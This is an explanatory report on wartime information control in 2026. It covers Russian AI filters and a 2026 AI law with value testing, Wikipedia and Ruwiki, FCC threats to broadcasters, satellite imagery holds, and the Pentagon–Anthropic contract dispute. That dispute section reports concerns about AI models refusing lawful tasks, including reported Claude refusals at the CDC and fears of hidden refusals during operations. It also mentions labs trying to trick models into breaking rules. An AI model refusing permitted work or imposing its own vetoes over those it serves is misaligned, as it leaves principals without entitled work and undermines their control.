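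Censorship of AI-generated images of the war was blunter. In *Generic visuality of war?*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) compared Sber's image generator Kandinsky with the American model Midjourney in March 2024. For each of 41 Ukrainian cities, they asked both models for a professional photograph of the city under attack, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. They had planned to include Ukraine as a third force, but Kandinsky blocked every prompt that contained the word "Ukraine".

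Midjourney produced a picture every time. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts, including every one about a Russian attack, but it produced some pictures of NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities, which have never happened. A general rule against violent images would have blocked those too, so the filter seems to have depended on who was attacking.

The filter was also badly made from the state's point of view. Kandinsky blocked some prompts about cities "liberated" by Russia, the Kremlin's own word, and accepted some about cities "occupied" by Russia, wording that a Russian prosecutor might treat as a crime. The filter probably matched words and combinations of words regardless of what they meant together. Sber would have had little reason to refine it, because a picture that slipped through could cause legal trouble, while a blocked one usually just annoyed a user.

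Midjourney's freedom did not make its pictures accurate. When asked to show Popasna under Russian occupation, it drew an attractive, undamaged town with Orthodox churches, although the fighting had destroyed the real Popasna. Neither model showed many people, dead or alive. Midjourney users could at least rephrase their requests. Both models have changed since then.

### The AI law of July 2026

Until 2026 Russia had no law aimed specifically at AI models, though the laws on "fakes" and discrediting already applied to what developers published. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed much wider rules. That draft, which alarmed T-invariant and would have made developers liable if they had not taken "exhaustive measures", was never adopted. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes how lawyers, businesses and even bodies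 close to the government criticised its drafting, and how the authorities replaced it in June with a narrower bill. Putin signed that bill on 26 July.

The two texts differ most on labelling and liability. The first required labels on everything an AI model generated, according to www1.ru (2026), a Russian news site. The adopted law leaves the choice to users, and from March 2027 requires larger websites to give them a way to add a label. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that responsibility for what models produce was left to later regulations. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that companies can be liable for breaking the law itself but that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

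| | Draft of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI in general | Large general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory | Voluntary for users |
| Liability for unlawful output | Developers who knew or should have known, unless they took "exhaustive measures" | No detailed rules, left to later acts |
| Planned start | September 2027 | September 2026, with many duties from March 2027 |

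False or "discrediting" statements about the army are still illegal, as they were in 2022, whichever program generates them. The new law adds rewards for developers who can show that their models are loyal.

It creates two kinds of approved model. Both must come from Russian-controlled developers and run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. A "sovereign" model must be Russian at every stage of its development, and the developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including the training. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Pepeliaev Group, says a "national" model may use foreign components with an open licence as long as a Russian company controls its essential features. That exception matters to Yandex because it built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of a Chinese Qwen model.

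Both kinds must pass an assessment of whether they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists those values and names the United States and other "unfriendly" countries as threats to them. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

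The law does not itself tell developers what their models should say about the war, and it contains no list of forbidden questions, as the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) points out. It does not ban unapproved models outright, but the government may name uses for which only approved models are allowed, probably starting with state information systems, as Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). Systems already running in March 2027 can keep their existing models until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

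### Testing a model for its values

The government has not yet decided how to carry out the assessment. Under a plan that officials and companies discussed in the summer of 2026, a developer would test its own model, then submit a description of its architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would put a special set of questions to the model, check its answers, and try to trick it into breaking its own rules. The ministry would make the final decision. The FSB, Russia's security service, and FSTEC, an agency for technical security and export control, would help write the criteria, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026).

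A developer could decline the test and stay on the market, but only approved models would get an advantage in government purchasing and access to data from state systems. The organisers said agencies would adopt approved models first in education and public services. Going without approval would be hard for Sber and Yandex, which depend on state contracts and goodwill. American officials had similar leverage over publishers in 1917 through the second-class postal rate.

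The decree's values include patriotism, justice and "historical memory", which leaves it unclear how an examiner would score an answer about Bucha. Experts told the newspaper Vedomosti that turning such ideas into measurable criteria was the main unsolved problem. They wanted a fixed set of questions, repeatable results and rules for retesting a model after an update. A vague standard would encourage developers to block too much, as the March draft would have.

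Much depends on how the test treats refusals. If laboratories only look for forbidden statements, a model can pass by refusing to answer, and Kraynov's 2024 policy would make sense again. If they measure agreement with official values, a refusal may count as a failure. There are official signs of both approaches. In April 2026 Deputy Minister Alexander Shoitov, whose ministry had drafted the law, called for censorship of both input and output that would block certain questions. The Presidential Academy, a state university, has published a benchmark for "ideological sovereignty" that ranks assistants on how well their answers match national values, with Alice in first place.

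The details may still change. On 9 October 2026, Tatyana Matveeva, head of the president's department for information technology, said the regulations on values were still being drafted, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026).

### Wikipedia's answer

Russian-language Wikipedia called the invasion an invasion from the day it started. On 1 March 2022 Roskomnadzor threatened to block the site over its article on the invasion, objecting to the figures for Russian military casualties and Ukrainian civilian deaths. The Wikimedia Foundation said it would not back down in the face of censorship, and the article stayed up.

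The demands grew to cover articles on the battle for Kyiv, war crimes, the bombing of the theatre in Mariupol and the Bucha massacre. On 26 April a Moscow court fined the foundation 5 million roubles, which the foundation estimated at about $65,000, for leaving the articles up. The foundation appealed in June, arguing that people had a right to know the facts of the war and that Russia had no jurisdiction over an American organisation. Its lawyer Stephen LaPorte said that the court had in effect treated well-sourced information as disinformation because it contradicted the government. At that point the foundation had not complied with any Russian order about the war.

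Courts imposed more fines, including one of 2 million roubles that November. In July 2022 Roskomnadzor had also ordered search engines to warn users that the foundation was breaking Russian law. Such a warning makes the site somewhat less credible to people who trust the regulator, though other readers probably also learned from it where to find an account the government disliked.

These demands were meant to control opinion, with the partial exception of those about casualty figures. Volunteers had taken the figures from published sources and included both governments' claims, so Ukraine's army would have learned little from them.

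### What made refusal possible

The Wikimedia Foundation had no office, staff or business in Russia, so a court could fine it but had almost nothing to seize. It carries no advertising and is funded mainly by donations from other countries, so losing its Russian readers would have hurt its mission far more than its income. Yandex had offices, data centres, thousands of employees and nearly all its customers in Russia. Courage may have played a part in the different outcomes, but Yandex's managers also faced a risk of prison that the foundation's managers in San Francisco did not.

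Encryption also helped Wikipedia. Russian internet providers can see that someone is visiting the site but not which article they are reading, so the government cannot block one article without blocking all of them. It learned this in August 2015, when Roskomnadzor ordered a block over an article about a form of cannabis and reversed it within about a day. A lasting block would have cut off the students, teachers and presumably officials who used the rest of the encyclopedia. In May 2023 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that Russia had no plans to block Wikipedia for the time being.

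The foundation also leaves the writing to volunteers, who must use published sources, and anyone can see how a page has changed. When a government objects to a sentence, the foundation can point to an open process that it did not control. That made its refusal easier to explain, but it left the volunteers exposed to state pressure.

### Who paid for it

Police in neighbouring Belarus arrested Mark Bernstein, one of the most active editors of Russian-language Wikipedia, in Minsk on 11 March 2022. A pro-government Telegram channel had just published his personal details and accused him of spreading anti-Russian falsehoods. A court later sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom, which limited his movements but did not put him in prison. The Wikimedia Foundation could do little for him except protest.

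Russian volunteers had their own association, Wikimedia RU, which was separate from the foundation and had no power over the articles. Its director, Stanislav Kozlovsky, had taught at Moscow State University for about 25 years. In December 2023 he lost his post there after the university learned that the authorities were about to declare him a foreign agent, and the association decided to close. The Justice Ministry added him to the foreign agent register in 2024. Medvedev had threatened Yandex's managers with the same label, but the threat was not carried out.

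The Wikimedia Foundation refused and stayed largely unharmed, while volunteers who had not made that decision suffered the consequences. The foundation could reasonably answer that many of those volunteers wanted the articles to stay, and that deleting the articles would have betrayed the editors who had taken risks to write them. Anonymous editing protected some volunteers, but not those whose names were already public.

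### Ruwiki

Supporters of the state got around Wikipedia's refusal by copying the encyclopedia. In May 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, who had led Wikimedia RU for years, announced Ruwiki, a site built from Russian Wikipedia's roughly 1.9 million articles. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its text, so neither he nor the authorities needed the Wikimedia Foundation's consent. The volunteers removed Medeyko as director and barred him from editing Wikipedia. Ruwiki opened fully in January 2024.

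Most articles on Ruwiki, a Russian fork of Wikipedia, are the same as the originals, which makes it useful and gives readers little reason for suspicion. Its rules require articles to comply with Russian law, so its editors have rewritten passages on the war and on the territories Russia has annexed. An article on a Ukrainian city has the same layout and encyclopedic tone as one on a chemical element, and nothing marks which passages are volunteers' work and which are the state's version. Anyone who can still open Wikipedia can compare the two.

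Ruwiki also weakens Wikipedia's protection against being blocked. Shadayev's ministry had to consider what Russians would lose without Wikipedia, and they would lose less once most of it existed elsewhere. Even so, the authorities had not blocked Wikipedia by the end of 2024. Ruwiki may matter to AI developers too, because it offers them a large, well-written body of text that already complies with Russian law. A model that is trained on it or searches it needs less filtering.

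### Could an AI developer do the same?

Russian courts have no more power over the Western developers of AI assistants than they had over the foundation. But Wikipedia could refuse and still be read in Russia without special software. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not available from Russian internet addresses, and people there reach them mostly through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Their developers would therefore keep far fewer readers informed by refusing. Samokhodskyi argues that their absence leaves the market to Yandex and DeepSeek, and that Western companies are unintentionally helping to isolate Russians.

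A developer that returned and opened a Moscow office would be closer to Yandex's position. Encryption would protect it less than it protected Wikipedia, because the state could demand changes to the assistant itself without blocking anything. The developer also could not say that independent volunteers had written the answers under public rules, since its own staff train the model and set the filters. It could reduce the risk by publishing its rules and keeping its staff and computers abroad. Releasing the model's weights would reduce the risk further, because Russians could run their own copies after a ban, much as tens of thousands of people downloaded offline copies of Russian Wikipedia when the threats began in March 2022.

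The foundation was also defying a foreign government, without objection from its own. No American regulator threatened its tax status over the Bucha article, and American courts were unlikely to help Moscow collect the fines. An American developer under pressure from Washington would be resisting its own government, but it would have the protection of the First Amendment, which Yandex's managers did not have.

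## The United States and the Iran war of 2026: threats to broadcasters, requests to technology firms

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. A ceasefire that began on 8 April collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict was still unresolved in early December.

During the war, the head of the American broadcasting regulator threatened television stations over their reporting, which was a form of opinion control. The US government also asked for limits on satellite pictures of the region, citing operational secrecy. Both measures affected reporting that AI assistants depend on when they search the web, though neither was about the assistants themselves.

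### A warning to broadcasters

On 14 March Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote on X that broadcasters "running hoaxes and news distortions" had a chance to "correct course before their license renewals come up". He added that stations would lose their licences if they did not operate in the public interest. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), a running record of his actions, quotes the post.

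Carr had attached a post in which President Donald Trump accused the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and other media of wanting the United States to lose the war. Trump also complained of "an intentionally misleading headline" about the military action, according to The Verge's *Brendan Carr Iran broadcast license threat* (2026). The FCC has no authority over newspapers. Neither man pointed to a particular broadcast, so a station manager who wanted to comply had to guess which reports were the problem, as socialist editors did in 1917.

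The next day Trump wrote that he was "thrilled" to see Carr looking at the licences of "Corrupt and Highly Unpatriotic" news organisations. He accused the media of spreading Iranian disinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump ‘Thrilled’ With FCC’s Carr Warning Networks on Coverage* (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists (2026) reported that he had also said "fake news" media should be considered to be committing treason. Mijares Torres (2026) noted in *FCC’s Carr threatens TV broadcast licenses over news coverage* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had objected to war coverage that "makes the president look bad". These complaints concerned falsehood and disloyalty rather than disclosing military secrets.

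Carr later told reporters that his comments "weren't actually on the Iran war" and that he had only quoted a post. But the post was about the war, and Trump had welcomed Carr's warning as a response to war coverage, so station owners had little reason to think the warning was about anything else.

### What the FCC can do

The FCC licenses individual stations, including those the national networks own and the independent ones that carry network programmes. It does not license the networks themselves, cable channels or streaming services. It can act against a station for "news distortion", but its guidance limits this to deliberate distortion of a factual report and excludes opinions and honest mistakes.

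Carr's appeal to the public interest has a legal basis. In July he argued on the Fox Business Network that broadcasters must "operate in the public interest" in exchange for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). But if an official may revoke a licence because war coverage seems unpatriotic, that obligation becomes a duty to support the government. Mijares Torres writes that revoking licences over content would be an unprecedented expansion of the FCC's powers.

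Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, replied to Carr on 16 March that no licences were due for renewal until 2028. She said his threats "would not survive judicial scrutiny", but she thought their chilling effect was real. Events in September 2025 support her on the chilling effect. Carr had suggested then that stations were risking their licences by showing the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Apparently in response, Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, pulled the show from its 32 ABC stations, Sinclair dropped it too, and ABC suspended it for six days.

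### The review of ABC's licences

The FCC's next step had no declared connection with the war. On 28 April it ordered Disney, which owns ABC, to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight ABC-owned stations, which were not due to expire until between December 2028 and August 2031. The order cited possible unlawful discrimination, apparently a reference to the company's diversity programmes. But it came one day after Trump had demanded that ABC fire Kimmel for joking that the president's wife had the glow of "an expectant widow".

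ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the commission had gone more than half a century without demanding an early renewal until the day before this order. A lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press wrote in *Brendan Carr Bricks His Jimmy Kimmel Bank Shot* of never having seen one in two decades of practice. ABC also argued that the commission could not lawfully grant the renewals so early. If so, ABC could gain nothing from the review, which could end only in refusal or years of hearings.

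The complaint describes how the review affected an editorial decision. On 16 July Trump repeated his claims of rigged elections in an evening address. ABC chose not to broadcast it live but, according to the complaint, considered the risk of retaliation and streamed it online, "which it ordinarily would not have done". ABC had an interest in saying this because it helped its lawsuit, but news organisations rarely acknowledge that a threat has changed what they showed. Trump still said during the speech that ABC and NBC should lose their licences. Six days later Carr said the review would take ABC's decision into account.

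ABC and Disney sued on 18 August, relying on the Supreme Court's *Vullo* ruling, which bars officials from using their powers to suppress a view. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the early review. She found that ABC was likely to win its First Amendment claim and wrote, "This is not a close case." The Justice Department had argued that stopping the review would keep the FCC from checking whether stations were meeting their legal duties. The FCC called the decision wrong and said it expected to win eventually.

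AliKhan refused ABC's request that she also forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to change its editorial choices. According to Kunzelman and Bedayn, in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, she refused because ABC had not said what future threats it might face. Her order therefore does not stop Carr from posting another warning like the one in March.

Gomez said the ruling showed the FCC to be "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged", as Commander (2026) reported in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*. That may be too optimistic, because ABC had been under review for almost seven months and few station owners can pay for a lawsuit as easily as Disney can. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's record, which runs to the day of the ruling, lists no licence case against any station over its coverage of Iran, but it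 cannot show whether stations toned down that coverage after Carr's post.

AI developers do not need broadcast licences, so Carr could not make the same threat to them. However, many of them sell to the government, as do the satellite companies.

### Planet Labs and the missing pictures

Planet Labs, a Californian company, runs a large fleet of satellites that photograph the Earth, and sells the pictures to governments, companies and news organisations. It restricted its pictures of the war in three steps. The first was a 96-hour delay, according to The Wire's *Trump asks satellite imaging firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold visuals*. On 10 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks, as Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the pictures to attack the United States and its allies.

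On 4 April Planet told customers by email that it would withhold pictures until the conflict ended, because the American government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the restricted area covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and other active conflict zones in the region. Planet applied the hold retroactively to pictures taken since 9 March. The two-week delay had already run out for some of them, so customers probably lost access to pictures they had been able to see.

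Planet would still release some pictures under what it called "managed distribution". It decided case by case, for urgent, "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest, and only if it judged that the pictures posed no risk to safety. Reports of the policy mention no published criteria and no appeal. By contrast, an American editor in 1942 could read the code's list of subjects and take a dispute with the navy to Byron Price.

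### How voluntary the request was

Planet said it would "voluntarily withhold" the pictures, but it had reasons to agree that a newspaper would not have had. Under a 1992 law, an American company needs a Commerce Department licence to operate a private satellite that photographs the Earth. The licensing rules let the government order limits on what the company photographs or sells when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control. None of the reports on Planet mentions such an order, but a company that knows one could follow has less reason to refuse a request.

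The government is also the satellite companies' main customer, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. Congress may increase the leverage this gives the government. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government.

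Accounts conflict over who received the request. Planet said the government had asked every provider, but its competitor Vantor told Reuters that nobody had contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor was already limiting who could buy pictures of places where American and allied forces were operating, which it said was its own long-standing policy, so officials may have seen no need to ask. The Pentagon declined to comment. Without the text of the request, outsiders cannot tell whether it contained a threat, which an American court would consider in a jawboning case.

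### Security and embarrassment

The military argument for the hold is strong. Iran already knew the locations of the bases it was attacking, but a recent satellite picture could show where aircraft were parked or whether the last missile had hit. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran might be obtaining commercial pictures, partly through other adversaries of the United States. Israel's censor restricted reports of missile impacts for the same reason.

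After a two-week delay, most pictures of ships and aircraft would already have been out of date. The longer hold mainly protects things that don't move, such as fuel tanks, radars and damaged hangars. It is hardest to justify for Iranian territory, since Iran can inspect its own bombed bases without a satellite. But a single rule for the whole region avoids revealing which places the Americans consider sensitive.

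Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas. If it did, the restriction would hinder American newspapers more than Iran, since the newspapers would have to rely on a Chinese supplier or go without the pictures.

The block on satellite imagery deprived journalists of one of their few means of checking official claims about places they could not visit. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the consequences. Early in the war, satellite pictures had shown American missile strikes on civilian targets, and damage to American bases that was worse than the administration had admitted. They had also helped document the attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Researchers who track destruction in Gaza use free pictures from the European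 Space Agency, but they need sharper commercial ones to identify the buildings and the weapons used.

Both sides of this argument can cite a picture of a damaged American base, because Iran can learn from it that its missiles hit and voters can learn that their government understated the losses. The navy faced the same conflict in 1942, when it hid the sinking of its ships in the Pacific. The evidence shows only that concealment was one effect of the restrictions, although the headline on Abdel-Ghani's article presents it as their purpose.

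### Whether access has returned

Planet reopened part of its archive in early July, while the ceasefire still held (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). For about three months, the public had been unable to use its pictures to check what the bombing had achieved. Kener's Russian-language report *250,000 Images Show the Scale of Destruction in Iran* (2026) put the number of restored pictures at about 250,000, all taken since 9 March. They covered almost 800 sites in Iran. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the BBC used them to study the areas around Bushehr and Isfahan and found destroyed aircraft, sunken vessels and military districts with hardly a building left standing.

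The ceasefire collapsed a few days later. By November, Planet was again telling customers that it was limiting access at the government's request. Abdel-Ghani writes that the restrictions on satellite pictures had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Some of these areas have no official American military presence, which weakens the argument that the restrictions protect troops. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon help people assess harm to civilians.

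It is unclear whether Planet imposed a new hold after July or had reopened access only to its older pictures. Some recent material still reached the press, including a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il reported that satellite companies were still restricting pictures of the Middle East.

### Complaints about AI assistants

The accounts of Carr's threats and of the satellite restrictions mention no official demand about what AI assistants said about the war. Because these accounts deal with other industries, the omission is weak evidence that no official made one. The public learned of the satellite request because Planet told its customers about it. An AI developer could receive a similar request and change its assistant's instructions without telling anyone.

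Pressure did come from an advocacy group, the Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that monitors the media. On 2 March its researchers asked six assistants whether Hegseth was right to require AI companies with Pentagon contracts "to support all legal U.S. defense programs". Hegseth was then in a dispute with the developer Anthropic over the terms of its contract. Grok answered that he was right. ChatGPT replied that there was "no single correct answer", and Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI did not take his side either. MRC Free Speech America, the centre's project on technology companies, called the five hedged answers "anti-U.S. military bias" at a time when Iran was bombing American bases.

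The test does not show how assistants described the war, because the question was about a contract policy. The question also asked for an opinion, and a developer with a neutrality policy would normally want its assistant to respond by setting out both positions. The group counted 20 "leftist" sources in the five answers and three from right of centre, but it classed Politico, the Washington Post and the public broadcaster PBS as "leftist". Claude may favour Anthropic, the company that trained it, but that would not explain why ChatGPT also hedged, since OpenAI had just signed its own Pentagon contract.

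The Media Research Center has as much right as a newspaper to criticise an assistant, and it cannot fine a developer or take away its licence. But Dan Schneider, a vice president of its free speech project, urged the government to stop buying assistants that, in his view, rank "woke ideas" above the truth or the country's security. If officials did so because of an assistant's answers to the public, that would be state pressure. A footnote in ABC's lawsuit shows that the centre also petitioned the FCC to deny the network's licence renewals.

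## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026: contract, blacklist and lawsuit

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's model, Claude, not about what Claude told the public about a war. It matters here because officials used or threatened powers that could also be used to pressure a developer over its model's answers. They ended contracts, labelled the company a security risk, told other firms to drop it, and raised the possibility of using a Korean War law that allows the government to compel production. Anthropic refused their terms and sued. By December 2026 it had won in one federal court and lost in another.

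### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Officials had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and they recorded no concern about it as a supplier before March 2026.

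Anthropic restricts Claude partly by training it with a written constitution and partly through a usage policy that customers must accept. The policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it had no technical means of enforcing this policy.

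In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and outsiders can rarely challenge a secret military programme in court.

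Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

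On 26 February Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

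Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. That morning Michael, who had just called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They had not reached a deal when Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

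Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. In 2023, President Joe Biden used a different part of the act to order developers to report on their most powerful AI models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

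Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has ruled on whether the act could force a developer to change a model. An order to keep supplying the existing military version of Claude would have been the easiest to defend. The government could also have argued that removing the two prohibitions required no new product, because they were only contract terms. Anthropic could have replied that the rules under the act let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but that phrase fits prices and payment dates better than limits on surveillance.

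An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to justify. The same rules excuse a company from supplying an item it does not make, and a model with different values is arguably a different item. Engineers would also have had to create it, which goes well beyond giving an order priority. Anthropic could also have raised the First Amendment, although American courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech.

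The act would be a poor tool for controlling what an assistant tells the public about a war, because it exists to get the government goods and services for defence, and the army does not buy civilians' conversations with chatbots. Officials could perhaps order a special version for their own staff, but that would leave the public version unchanged.

Lin thought the threat damaged the government's case, since the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The two positions are less contradictory than she suggested, because an army that depends on a supplier it cannot replace has more reason to worry about that supplier's reliability. Her point is stronger when applied to Michael's email, since an official who really feared sabotage is unlikely to have hurried to sign a new contract.

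### A supplier's veto

The Pentagon's case rested on who should decide what the armed forces do. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. The maker of a fighter aircraft does not tell the air force which lawful missions it may fly, and a country whose suppliers could each add conditions would have trouble fighting. Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

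This problem is worse with AI than with aircraft. A developer trains its model to decline some tasks, and neither the developer nor the customer can list in advance everything the model will refuse. Swingle warned of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". If a model stops mid-operation, soldiers may die, whether its makers acted out of malice or conscience. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

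Officials could also point to some incidents. In 2025 Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By Michael's account, Anthropic had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to its rules, and no commander would want to depend on such a call.

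The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government at first said Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but later dropped that claim and cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes.

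Katsas answered that the Pentagon could not stay safe by keeping an old model, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will need better models, and Anthropic will decide how to train them. Testing reduces the risk that a new model will refuse but can't remove it, since testers may not think of the situation in which it will do so.

All this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. It may also justify keeping Claude out of the weapons and software that contractors build for the military, but it does not justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

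### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which dates from 2011, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 extends to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the 2018 act.

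In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerned covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less drastic measures, but nothing in the record suggested that he had. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came instead from Michael, who was running the negotiations. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, and Lin saw no emergency that would excuse this.

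Lin struck down the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's order to contractors, and stopped most of the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had not taken final action. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

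Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. In their view, Anthropic did this whenever it trained Claude to refuse a task. The definition therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading the law covers almost any developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Katsas also found that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

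| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, one judge | 25 September 2026, 2 to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2011) | Supply chain security act (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
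| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

### Punished for speech, or for refusing a term?

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the government's measures seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech had caused the measures.

Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech had been a "substantial motivating factor". Once the company had shown that it was, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. He saw "no causal connection", so he did not need to ask what the government would otherwise have done.

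They also drew opposite conclusions from the same sequence of events. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only when Amodei finally rejected the term. Hegseth's post called Anthropic's behaviour a textbook case of "how not *to do business*" with the Pentagon (the judge's emphasis, as Reason quotes the opinion). Katsas treated the insults around that complaint as incidental.

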